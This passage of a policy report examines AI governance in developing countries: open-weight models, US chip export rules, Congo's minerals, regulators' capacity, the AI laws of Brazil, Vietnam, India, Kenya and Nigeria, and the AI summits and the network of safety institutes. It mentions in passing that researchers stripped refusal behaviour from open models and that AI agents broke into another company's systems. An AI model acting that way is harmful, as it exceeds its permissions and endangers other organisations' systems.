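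Developing countries already use this freedom. AfriqueQwen, which Azime and colleagues tested in African languages, is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. Small models are also improving. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open American model, matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Smaller models need fewer chips, so export licences are less of an obstacle.

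The freedom that open weights give a country has limits, however. A national health service with millions of users would still need many chips, whether owned or rented. The country would also have no say in future models, and if Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, users would keep the last one but fall steadily further behind. The open models in Azime and colleagues' study also handled harmful requests in African languages considerably worse than the best closed ones.

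Publishing weights also makes misuse harder to prevent. For research, Yoon and colleagues removed the tendency to refuse from four open models, and a criminal could do the same. The developer can't repair or withdraw copies already on other people's computers. Developing economies gain a lot from free models, but where their defences are weak, a ransomware gang that uses one will do more damage.

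The 2025 tier rule avoided this conflict. It required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights altogether. A future rule might require developers to know who is using a dangerous model, which would amount to banning open release. This would probably harm developing countries more than any other rule governments might impose on frontier developers. If only the United States imposed such a ban, Chinese companies could still publish their models, so the ban would mainly leave users with fewer suppliers to choose from.

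### Cobalt and other minerals

Congo and South Africa linked AI to minerals at the UN. They reasoned that the AI industry depends on African materials, so African countries deserve more than the price of the ore, such as processing plants at home or a part in writing the rules.

Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has shown that it can move the market. In 2025 it banned exports and later replaced the ban with quotas, and the price more than doubled. But cobalt gives Congo rather little leverage over AI in particular, because most of it goes into batteries for cars and electronics. Data centres use batteries for backup power, and chipmakers need only tiny amounts of cobalt. Tantalum is more closely tied to AI because it is used in small components on server boards, and Congo and Rwanda together mine about half of the world's supply.

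Charging more for these metals would bring Congo money but little influence, because they are a negligible part of a server's cost. Cutting off supply would get more attention, but companies have stockpiles and can redesign components. Chinese companies also own many of Congo's mines and refine most of its cobalt, so an embargo would hurt them before it affected an American AI developer. Congo can probably use its minerals to help secure a refinery, but they are unlikely to get it a say in how OpenAI tests its models.

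### What rules for frontier developers would cost

A rule that binds only developers of frontier models would apply to almost no company in a developing economy. It could still affect those developers' customers there by raising prices or delaying access.

Suppose a developer with annual sales of $50 billion has to spend an extra $500 million on safety evaluations. If it passed the whole cost on, prices would rise by 1%, and a clinic that pays $100 a month would pay $101. If the tests delayed a new model by three months, the clinic would use the old one in the meantime. It would lose little by waiting unless the new model could do something important that the old one couldn't, such as understand the patients' language.

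Differing national rules could restrict access more than shared ones. If certification in one small country cost $2 million and a developer expected to sell only $500,000 of services there, it would not enter that market. A single test accepted by many countries would avoid this. In a July 2026 speech, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for globally harmonised rules and also worried about the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies, according to Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026). Harmonising rules and reducing that concentration are more compatible than the gatekeeping argument implies, provided that smaller countries help design the test.

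The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a fixed amount of computation. Very few companies could afford that much when the EU chose the figure, but chips improve every year. An Indian or Brazilian company could cross the threshold within a few years and face obligations that American companies did not have when they were the same size. Regulators can avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier moves. But if models above the old threshold are still dangerous, raising it would exempt some of them from the rules. Keeping the threshold where it is will therefore sometimes be right, even when latecomers have a fair complaint about it.

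### Telling protection from gatekeeping

A government's motives are hard to establish, and a rule written for honest security reasons can still shut out other countries. How a rule works is easier to observe, so the table applies four questions to the American chip rule of November 2026.

| Question | Sign of protection | Sign of gatekeeping | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt? | Any buyer who passes the same checks | Companies from the country that made the rule | American-owned buyers whose suppliers report the sale |
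| Is there evidence against each listed country? | Yes, and it is public | No | Suspicious trade data for Malaysia, no explanation for Brazil |
| Could a narrower measure work? | The government uses it | The government ignores it | Researchers are still studying checks on where chips are |
| What happens to ordinary applications? | Quick approval for universities and hospitals | Long delays or unexplained refusals | Too early to know |

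The narrower measure would be location verification, which lets regulators find out where a chip is. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in it. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how well it would work and at what cost. If it proves reliable, a Brazilian bank could show that its chips were still in Brazil, and the case for licensing the whole country would be much weaker. Some governments would still object to a foreign agency tracking equipment in their data centres.

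The licensing record will probably be the best evidence. If the Commerce Department published how many applications it received from each country, how long decisions took and how many it refused, anyone could compare its treatment of a Thai university with that of an American-owned company next door. Fast approvals would suggest that the rule is aimed at smugglers. If Thai buyers waited a year while American cloud companies expanded, Dar's description would fit, whatever the officials intended.

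Safety rules also differ in whom they burden. Mandatory testing of frontier models would fall mainly on the American and Chinese companies that build them, and a country like Kenya would notice only a slightly higher price or a short wait. The chip rule mainly burdens buyers outside the United States and exempts American ones, so developing countries have much more reason to be suspicious of it than of testing.

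## What it takes to regulate AI and to negotiate about it

To challenge the American chip rule, Brazil needs engineers who can judge whether tracking the chips would work as well as licensing them, lawyers who can find the rule's weak points, and diplomats with time to argue about it in Washington. Testing a chatbot before a health ministry buys it takes a different mix of people, so a country can have plenty of one kind of capacity and almost none of another.

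Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, divide the continent's shortages into infrastructure, access and human skills. These categories work well for describing what a country needs to build and use AI, but it also needs legal powers to regulate AI and diplomats to negotiate about it.

| What a government needs | What it can't do without it | Partial substitute |
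|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Judge a company's safety claims or design a test | University researchers on contract |
| A regulator with legal powers | Demand documents, order changes or impose fines | Existing data protection, consumer and banking law |
| Money | Keep its specialists or defend a decision on appeal | Fees from regulated companies, or a regional body |
| Compute | Run large models itself in order to test them | Mid-sized open models on rented machines |
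| Access to models | Test a closed model before release | Results that another country's institute shares |
| Diplomats | Influence a text before others settle it | A regional bloc or a shared adviser |

Regulators can achieve a lot with legal powers even where the other resources are scarce. In July 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection agency fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, $220 million over its handling of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Also in July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and let them refuse. Neither agency had an AI law or needed to run a model. But this approach works only when the offence is visible from outside the company, for example in its privacy policy. An agency would need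 engineers to find out whether a model helps people make weapons.

Negotiating about AI takes more than one diplomat, which is easy to overlook because one person can fill a country's seat. Governments discuss AI in at least seven forums, which meet in different cities and often work on drafts for months beforehand. A foreign ministry with a single official for all digital matters will usually see a text only when others have nearly finished it. It can then accept the text or object, but can do little to rewrite it. In other negotiations, small states share the work. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries in Geneva, has advised its members in international talks since 1995. Sharing works less well on AI if the members want different things, as Argentina and Brazil do.

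### The cost of a safety institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-funded bodies of its kind. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million), or about 0.0024% of British output. The table shows what the same share of output would come to in two smaller economies.

| Country | Annual output | 0.0024% of output |
|---|---|---|
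| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $88 million |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $3.2 million |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $20,000 |

Kenya could employ 32 specialists if each cost $100,000 a year, including an office and equipment. Local salaries are lower, but people who can test frontier models can move abroad or work remotely for foreign companies, so the government would have to pay close to the international rate. São Tomé and Príncipe could not afford even the cheapest refurbished machine that runs a very large open model, which costs about $40,000.

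A team of 32 AI specialists would be substantial by African standards, but Kenya's data protection commissioner already has many other duties. In September 2023 the commissioner fined a digital lender, a restaurant and a school a total of about 9.4 million shillings (some $64,000) for misusing people's data or photographs. It would take 50 such rounds of fines to pay for the AI team's annual cost of $3.2 million. A government could reasonably decide that spending an extra $3.2 million on ordinary cases like these would protect more people.

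The calculation also shows that a country's ability to pay for an institute depends more on the size of its economy than on income per head. India's people are far poorer than Britain's, but its economy is about as large, so it could fund an institute on the British scale with the same share of its output. Most African and Caribbean countries would have to pool their money to do the same.

### What surveys and rankings measure

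Hardly anyone has measured how many people working for regulators in developing countries understand AI. *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from an online survey of students and staff, mostly at universities, in Ghana, Kenya, Namibia, Rwanda and Zambia. Regulators would recruit from this group.

About half of the respondents (49%) were unfamiliar with AI policies and regulations, and only 4% called themselves very familiar or expert. Most (69%) were unsure whether their country had a national AI policy or strategy, while 17% said it didn't and 14% said it did. Four of the five countries, all except Namibia, appear on Okolo and Raji's list of African states that had a strategy or draft policy by July 2025, and about 84% of the respondents came from those four. Most respondents therefore lived in a country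 with a strategy or draft policy that they didn't know about.

The survey had 156 responses, 57.8% from Ghana and only about six from Zambia, so it can't support comparisons between countries. The researchers circulated it through university networks, so people with no connection to AI education probably had little chance to answer, and the general public may know even less than the respondents. Microsoft, which sells AI in these countries, paid for the study. The funding is more likely to have affected the study's focus on skills and partnerships than the answers about policy.

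Students also had little training in AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 1.43 for taking part in AI coursework or research, which corresponds to "occasionally". About half of all respondents said cost was an obstacle, and over a third mentioned slow or expensive internet. If few graduates have built or tested a model, a regulator can't solve its staff shortage just by advertising more posts.

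Readiness rankings cover far more countries but measure something different. The best-known ranking, by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, has given governments credit for publishing an AI strategy, so a government can improve its rank by hiring a consultant to write one. This may help explain why Mexico, which has a much larger technology industry but no national strategy in force, ranks behind Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The rankings also combine the skills of private companies with those of the state. A foreign government therefore can't use them to judge whether a country's regulator could examine a lending model next month.

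A count of regulators' engineers, their budgets and the AI cases they had completed would be more useful, and cheap to collect.

### Brazil's unfinished AI bill

National AI strategies are plans that companies have no legal duty to follow. Aryee and colleagues cite research that found that at least twelve African countries had strategies in 2025, but only three had fully developed AI policy frameworks. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that the safety language in the strategies goes beyond what these states can carry out. Brazil has tried to go much further than a strategy. Its Senate passed a general AI bill on 10 December 2024, after a committee had dealt with almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024).

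Brazil's AI bill sorts systems by how they affect people's lives and fundamental rights. Vilela, writing in a Brasília newspaper, lists four levels of risk: low, medium, high and excessive. The bill would ban excessive-risk systems, such as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and software that predicts crimes. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill would also require AI developers to pay copyright owners. A companion government bill would create a national system to regulate and govern AI.

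Senators softened the bill before passing it. Brasil de Fato reported that the senator in charge of the draft removed some passages to get the government and opposition to agree. They were in dispute over whether AI systems should have to respect "information integrity" and combat disinformation, so the concession seems to have been more about free speech than investment. But Brasil de Fato also listed the national industry confederation, Google and Meta among the bill's opponents, so there was commercial pressure too.

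The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote because the new draft was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Consulting the Senate was sensible, since any changes the Chamber makes have to go back there. Leaders later postponed the vote until after the October elections. At the start of October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

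Little time remains in this Congress. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). From February the right-wing Liberal Party will be the largest in Congress, with 121 seats in the lower house. Fleck and Martins (2026, *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?*) expect regulating technology to become extremely difficult after that. They may be too pessimistic about the AI bill, because Eduardo Gomes, the senator who negotiated its text, belongs to the Liberal Party.

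In the meantime, Brazil still has ways to regulate AI. The data protection authority has shown that it can stop an AI company, and the electoral court imposed AI requirements for the 2026 campaign, which Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) calls immediate and severe. Legislators are also working on narrower bills. In June 2026 a Chamber committee approved one that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

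### Vietnam, India, Kenya and Nigeria

Vietnam moved much faster. Its National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. The Ministry of Science and Technology is in charge of it. The law has three risk levels and a separate list of prohibited acts, whereas an earlier draft had a fourth level for unacceptable risk. Companies classify their own systems. Those with systems already running have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance, so many existing systems will not have to meet the law's heaviest duties until 2027. The law also offers start-ups financial support and supervised trials under lighter rules.

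A one-party state can pass a law quickly because it has few opponents to satisfy, but that is little evidence that it will enforce the law well. Self-classification also leaves a great deal to the companies' own judgment. The ministry promotes the industry it now regulates, which may make it reluctant to punish a large investor.

India decided against a general AI law. The guidelines it published in November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments, and favour innovation over restraint where the two conflict. The government had tried a stricter approach in March 2024, when it told large platforms to get permission before releasing insufficiently tested models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after founders and investors protested. Of the concessions in these five countries, this is the one most clearly made for the sake of business.

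India has still adopted binding rules where it saw a specific harm. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to label realistic AI-made images, audio and video, though the government dropped a proposal that the label cover at least a tenth of the image. Existing regulators, such as the central bank, can also set conditions for AI in the industries they supervise. This approach makes good use of scarce staff because a banking supervisor already understands lending, but it leaves gaps where no regulator exists or where one model causes problems in several industries at once.

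Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 is not binding. Its 2019 data protection law is binding, and limits decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. A 2023 bill would have created a professional society for robotics and AI and required licences to work in the field. Okolo and Raji report objections that the bill regulated too narrowly, lacked effective means of enforcement and could hinder innovation. These objections are consistent, because a licensing requirement can burden honest programmers without giving anyone the power to inspect dangerous systems.

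Nigeria is similar. Its four consolidated AI bills were still pending in mid-2025, while its data protection and consumer agencies already had strong powers. Okolo and Raji also criticise the main bill for lacking the technical detail regulators would need to apply it. Nigeria's strategy has one of the highest safety grades in Africa, but the country used ordinary consumer and data law to fine Meta $220 million.

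| Country | Binding rules that reach AI in late 2026 | Main enforcer | What lawmakers or officials softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Data protection law and electoral rules; the general AI bill is not yet law | Data protection authority, electoral court | Passages in the bill, during a dispute over disinformation |
| Vietnam | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Number of risk levels; deadlines for existing systems |
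| India | Labelling rules for AI-made media; laws for particular industries | IT ministry, existing regulators | Permission before releasing undertested models |
| Kenya | Data protection law | Data protection commissioner | Little to soften, as the strategy imposes no duties |
| Nigeria | Data protection and consumer law | Data protection and consumer agencies | Unclear, as the AI bills had not reached a final text |

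Income does not explain these choices well. India has more money and engineers for regulation than Vietnam, but has chosen lighter rules. It also has a larger software industry that objects to regulation.

### How European Union rules spread

A Kenyan company that sells software for screening job applications to a German employer falls under the EU's AI Act, because the Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so once the rules for such uses apply, the company will have to manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and appoint a representative in the EU. The Act does not apply to the company if it sells only in Kenya.

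EU rules can also reach countries that export no AI. A large developer that changes its product for Europe may sell the same version in Ghana because maintaining two is expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". The effect is less dependable for AI than for products such as chemicals, because a company can easily switch a safeguard on for European users and leave it off elsewhere.

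Governments also model their rules on the EU's. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, became a model for laws in many countries, including Brazil and Kenya, and Okolo and Raji see the AI Act starting to have a similar influence. The four risk levels in Brazil's AI bill closely resemble the Act's. The African Union's strategy differs more from the Act. It groups risks by the kind of harm: harm to the environment, harm from faulty or biased systems, harm to jobs and equality, and harm to African values. Okolo and Raji link the environmental group to pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria.

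Copying European rules has advantages for a small country. Drafting a technical law from scratch takes experts it may not have. Companies that already comply in Europe can reuse their paperwork, which helps because a small country can't expect a developer to pay for a special certificate just for its market. Local exporters would also have only one set of rules to learn.

Okolo and Raji report that critics of copying foreign AI rules point to differences in social norms, economies and the capacity to enforce. The difference in enforcement capacity seems the most serious. The AI Act depends on national supervisors, accredited testing bodies, detailed technical standards and a central AI Office in Brussels. A government that copies the duties but can't afford those institutions gets a law that careful companies obey at some cost while others ignore it. Even the EU has struggled, and in November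 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards were late.

*AI and the Global South*, a South Centre paper (Danish, 2026), recommends a "smart mix" of broad rules for risks that cut across the economy, detailed rules for the industries where AI matters most, and a way to find out what works. This is sound advice, though a ministry with two technicians can't do all of it at once. It would probably do best to start with one industry that already has a competent regulator, accept the documents the developer prepared for European regulators, and spend its own money testing what Europe won't, such as how the system performs in Hausa or in a clinic without a doctor.

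### Whether regulation deters investment

Technology companies often warn that regulation will drive investment away. Brazil's government repeatedly heard this warning about its digital markets bill, a separate proposal based partly on EU law that would stop the largest platforms from treating competitors unfairly. The government replied that the bill would encourage innovation by removing barriers the platforms had put up.

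Much of the public argument came from people with a stake in it. Fleck and Martins report that Google commissioned a study of the European law, and that a technology trade group paid for articles raising doubts about the bill's cost. A manager at Mozilla said that such rules usually allow more innovation, but Mozilla's browser competes with Google's, so the company would gain from the rules. The lower house has since approved the bill, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. That alone does not make it law, but deputies who had not finished the AI bill still backed a technology bill despite the argument about investment.

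The best evidence that rules can reduce investment comes from Europe. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, young technology companies in the EU attracted fewer deals and less money relative to those in the United States. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the regulation led to about a third of the apps in Google's store leaving, while the number of new apps fell by half.

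A finance minister would be right to take these large effects seriously. But the GDPR applied to almost every company that handled personal data, including two-person start-ups. Brazil's digital markets bill covers only groups with revenue above R$50 billion ($8.8 billion) worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil, so it would impose no direct costs on a start-up. The European studies are therefore more relevant to a general AI law such as Brazil's, and how relevant depends on how much that law demands of small companies. The studies also measure costs to business, not the value of better privacy.

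There is little evidence from developing countries on whether regulation deters investors. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, which attract most of Africa's venture capital, all have general data protection laws. These laws evidently didn't keep investors out, but the four countries are among the continent's biggest markets, so the laws may have had no effect either way. Investors worried about power cuts and a falling currency may give little thought to AI rules.

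Meta's behaviour gives some idea of what large companies do after they threaten to leave a country. In Nigeria, it warned in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram, but it kept them running after losing its appeal. In Brazil, it switched off its generative AI tools for a time in 2024 because of the data protection authority's objections. Both countries have huge numbers of users. A company might well carry out the same threat in Barbados, where it would lose little by leaving.

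Brazilian businesses have also complained about the lack of a law. According to Startupi, the postponed vote has left companies in a regulatory vacuum, but an opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argues that the current bill could undermine the predictability it promises. Both can be right, since an investor may prefer a clear, modest law to a strict one or to years of waiting.

Vietnam may soon provide better evidence of how AI law affects investment. Existing AI systems in health, education and finance have six months longer to comply than those in other industries. Researchers could compare investment in the two groups before, during and after that gap. If money moved out of the industries with the earlier deadline and returned once everyone had to comply, the law would be the likely cause. Companies know both deadlines in advance, which would make the result less clear,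 but the comparison would still be more informative than another study funded by a platform or a ministry.

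## Taking part in the AI summits and the network of safety institutes

A government can attend an AI summit only if the host invites it. The host also chooses the theme and drafts a declaration, which it revises after other governments comment. At the summit, each country signs the declaration or declines. Nobody votes, and a country that signs and then does nothing faces no penalty.

Most of the bargaining ends before a summit opens. On 10 February 2026, nine days before leaders met in New Delhi, EU officials received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Apart from placeholders for the number of countries and the signatories' names, it differed from the final text by little more than a few grammatical corrections. More than half a million people attended the summit in person, according to Narayanan and Danish's policy brief for the South Centre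 (May 2026), but they arrived too late to change the declaration.

Countries can also sign a declaration after the summit, as New Zealand did with the first one, almost a year later. Signing late requires very little of a small foreign ministry, but gives it no say in the wording. Okolo and Raji object to this kind of inclusion and want countries of the Global Majority to help start agreements, not just sign what others have drafted.

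### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Developing economies among them | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye, Ukraine | Study frontier risks together, build public testing capacity |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | The same, without Brazil and China but with Mexico | Work out which frontier risks are severe |
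| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, without the United States and Britain | Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and others | Narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations at first | About 40 | Voluntary initiatives on access, skills, science and trust |

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Ten of the 28 countries that took part were developing economies, and three of those were African.

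A smaller group also agreed to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, all rich, along with the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Six months later in Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate as a network of AI safety institutes, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. Developing countries had therefore helped describe the dangers of frontier AI but had no part in either agreement on testing for them.

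The Paris summit shifted its focus towards economic opportunity. India co-chaired it, and the declaration covered jobs, unequal access to AI and the market power of large companies. The summit also produced $400 million for Current AI, an initiative for AI in the public interest, and a coalition on AI's environmental effects whose 11 member governments included India, Kenya and Morocco. But Research ICT Africa reports that observers generally thought Paris produced fewer concrete results than the earlier summits.

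India was the first developing economy to host a summit in the series. Its declaration started with 88 signatories (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala soon joined, as Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The South Centre brief gives a total of 92 by March.

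The number of developing economies that signed had roughly quadrupled since Bletchley, but their share of signatories rose only from just over a third to a little under half, because many more European countries signed too. Research ICT Africa puts the Global South at 75% of signatories and the Global North at 35%, which adds up to 110%.

The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 signatories, twelve of them African states. Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, are not among them, although both had signed in Paris. The declaration's contents do not easily explain their absence, because it places no obligations on its signatories and is mostly about access and growth. South Africa later signed the much stricter September appeal.

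### The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations compared

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) and the New Delhi text both deal with AI but share few clauses.

| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | Misuse and loss of control could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology | No mention; understanding "potential security aspects" remains important |
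| Testing | Frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through tests; governments will develop testing tools | Recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Access | Notes the importance of bridging the digital divide, with no programme to do it | Recognises the importance of affordable AI resources; takes note of a voluntary charter and a platform for sharing successful uses |
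| Capacity-building | Welcomes policies that could help developing countries | Takes note of principles for retraining workers, a workforce guide and a network of scientific institutions |
| What happens next | Support for a research network on frontier safety; another meeting in 2024 | Continued cooperation, with no date |

The words "safe", "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, while "risk" or "risks" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi text and never in the Bletchley one.

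The Bletchley Declaration was also a loose agreement, and Kenya and Rwanda gave up nothing by signing it. Governments resolved to cooperate on frontier risk, but each country could classify risks in its own way, and models did not have to pass any test. The most demanding clause, on developers' responsibility, applied to companies in a few rich countries and China.

On access, the New Delhi signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives, a phrase that expresses neither approval nor disapproval in UN documents. The declaration specifies no amount of money or compute and sets no deadline. UN secretary-general António Guterres asked at the summit for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills, data and computing power in developing countries, but the declaration does not mention it.

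The summit's most specific result for many developing countries was an agreement with companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Frontier developers and Indian companies promised to publish insights into how people use AI and to strengthen tests in more languages and cultures. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, companies and governments will work together on test data and expertise for under-represented languages.

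This addresses a safety problem, since many models handle harmful requests worse in African languages than in English. But companies keep "flexibility" over which tools and methods they use, and report progress through a voluntary scheme. A company could test its model in Hausa, find that the safeguards fail and release it anyway. Amir Banifatemi, who oversees AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, told another session at the summit that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

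### Did more signatories mean less safety?

One explanation for the missing safety language is that it is harder to get 87 countries to agree than 28. Drafters remove whatever anyone objects to, and countries that put development first might object to talk of catastrophe. The declaration with the most signatories has the weakest wording on safety, which fits this explanation.

Ten developing economies accepted the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, and nine signed the Seoul statement on severe risks. Newcomers alone cannot explain the change in wording, because all of Bletchley's 28 countries except Nigeria and Türkiye were among the 89 signatories in New Delhi. If Britain, Japan or Germany had considered the old wording essential, they could have refused to sign without it, as Britain had refused to sign in Paris.

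A better explanation is that the United States and Britain had changed their priorities. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025. In Paris the next month, Vice-President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit declaration. Britain also declined, but on the grounds that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

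Britain therefore remained interested in severe risks but dropped some of the near-term risks that developing countries often raise. The American position changed more. At the end of the New Delhi summit, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI" and argued that concentrating on safety held back competition, according to Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026). The United States did sign the declaration this time, which it could accept because the text repeatedly used the word "voluntary".

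The institutes' network helps to separate the two explanations because its membership did not widen. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). Kenya was the only developing economy in the network at the time, so pressure from many poorer countries cannot explain the change. The members still test models, which matters more than the name, but the renaming shows that rich governments were already moving away from the language of safety before the New Delhi summit.

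American pressure only partly explains why India's summit declaration contained little on frontier risk, since the Paris declaration did too, although the United States refused to sign it. The French government wanted to attract investment, and India had already chosen light regulation at home, so both hosts would probably have chosen an undemanding text even without American pressure. Earlier drafts with each government's comments would show who removed what. Without those drafts, the hosts' preferences and the change in Washington appear to be the main causes, and the larger number of signatories appears to be a minor one.

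Narayanan and Danish view the New Delhi summit more favourably, arguing that many AI meetings had marginalised developing countries' priorities and that India put them at the centre. They are right about the agenda. Bletchley's signatories mentioned health, education and food security, but gave the needs of developing countries only part of one paragraph. In New Delhi, most of the seven themes were about access, skills or economic use.

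The correction was much weaker in substance. Research ICT Africa, a policy institute in Cape Town, calls the New Delhi commitments "operationally thin" and complains that nobody worked out how to fill gaps in infrastructure, compute or money. It also argues that debates about frontier risk neglect harm that is already happening, such as AI-enabled hatred and discrimination. The New Delhi declaration addresses neither frontier risk nor these existing harms. A development agenda had room for the existing harms, so the drafters could have included them without choosing between growth and safety.

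### What the institutes' network does

The network's members test models together, compare their methods and publish advice, but the network cannot approve a model or order a company to change one. It also intends to let countries "at all stages of development" share in the benefits of AI, according to its founding statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED).

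The network of safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members agreed on the name in San Diego, and Britain became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. Kenya is the only African member and the only developing economy.

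That month the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, written for outside evaluators who test models they did not build. It explains how to define a test's purpose, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best, keep records and find errors. A university in Lagos or Dhaka could use most of this advice even if its government is not a member.

Some of the members' discussion papers suit poorer countries too. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or compute to first identify the decision a test should inform, then start with light tests and run more thorough ones only if those find something. Singapore's institute recommends testing the whole system in realistic conditions, as well as the model inside it. That would help a health ministry choosing a chatbot for understaffed clinics.

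Membership matters more for what the network tests. Singapore led a joint language exercise that covered ten languages. The only African one was Kiswahili, which Kenyan staff judged. Hausa, Amharic and Yorùbá each have tens of millions of speakers, but the network had no members from the countries where most of those speakers live. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, so even a much larger network would have to leave out most of them.

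The exercise included Telugu and Farsi, although neither India nor Iran belongs to the network. A government outside the network may therefore be able to get models tested in its language by supplying translators and data. Members would still decide whether to include the language, which models to test and which kinds of harm to look for.

A tester who knows the language can notice problems that a translated English test would miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the New Delhi summit, summarised in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In some local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates word for word as "thrown away water", and a medical chatbot that took this literally could miss an emergency. A test for bioweapons or hacking would not reveal the mistake, and an evaluator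 in London would be unlikely to think to check for it.

The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. This is a sensible priority after agents broke into another company's systems in the summer, and developing countries with weak computer defences have a lot to gain from it. But one developing economy among ten members is poorly placed to get clinic chatbots or lending software onto the agenda. The three discussion papers the British institute lists came from Singapore, Canada and France.

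A country can join the network without a dedicated safety institute, as Kenya did before any African country had one. Having an institute does not guarantee a seat. India announced one in January 2025 but was not a member 18 months later. The European Union has its own seat, and the African Union could ask for the same. One small team could then bring in testers from several countries.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

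Researchers and civil society groups launched their own network, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its founders are India's Digital Futures Lab and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, South Africa's Global Center on AI Governance, Brazil's ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. The network is meant to collect evidence from places where people already use AI and bring it to developers and governments.

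It announced five projects for its first year:

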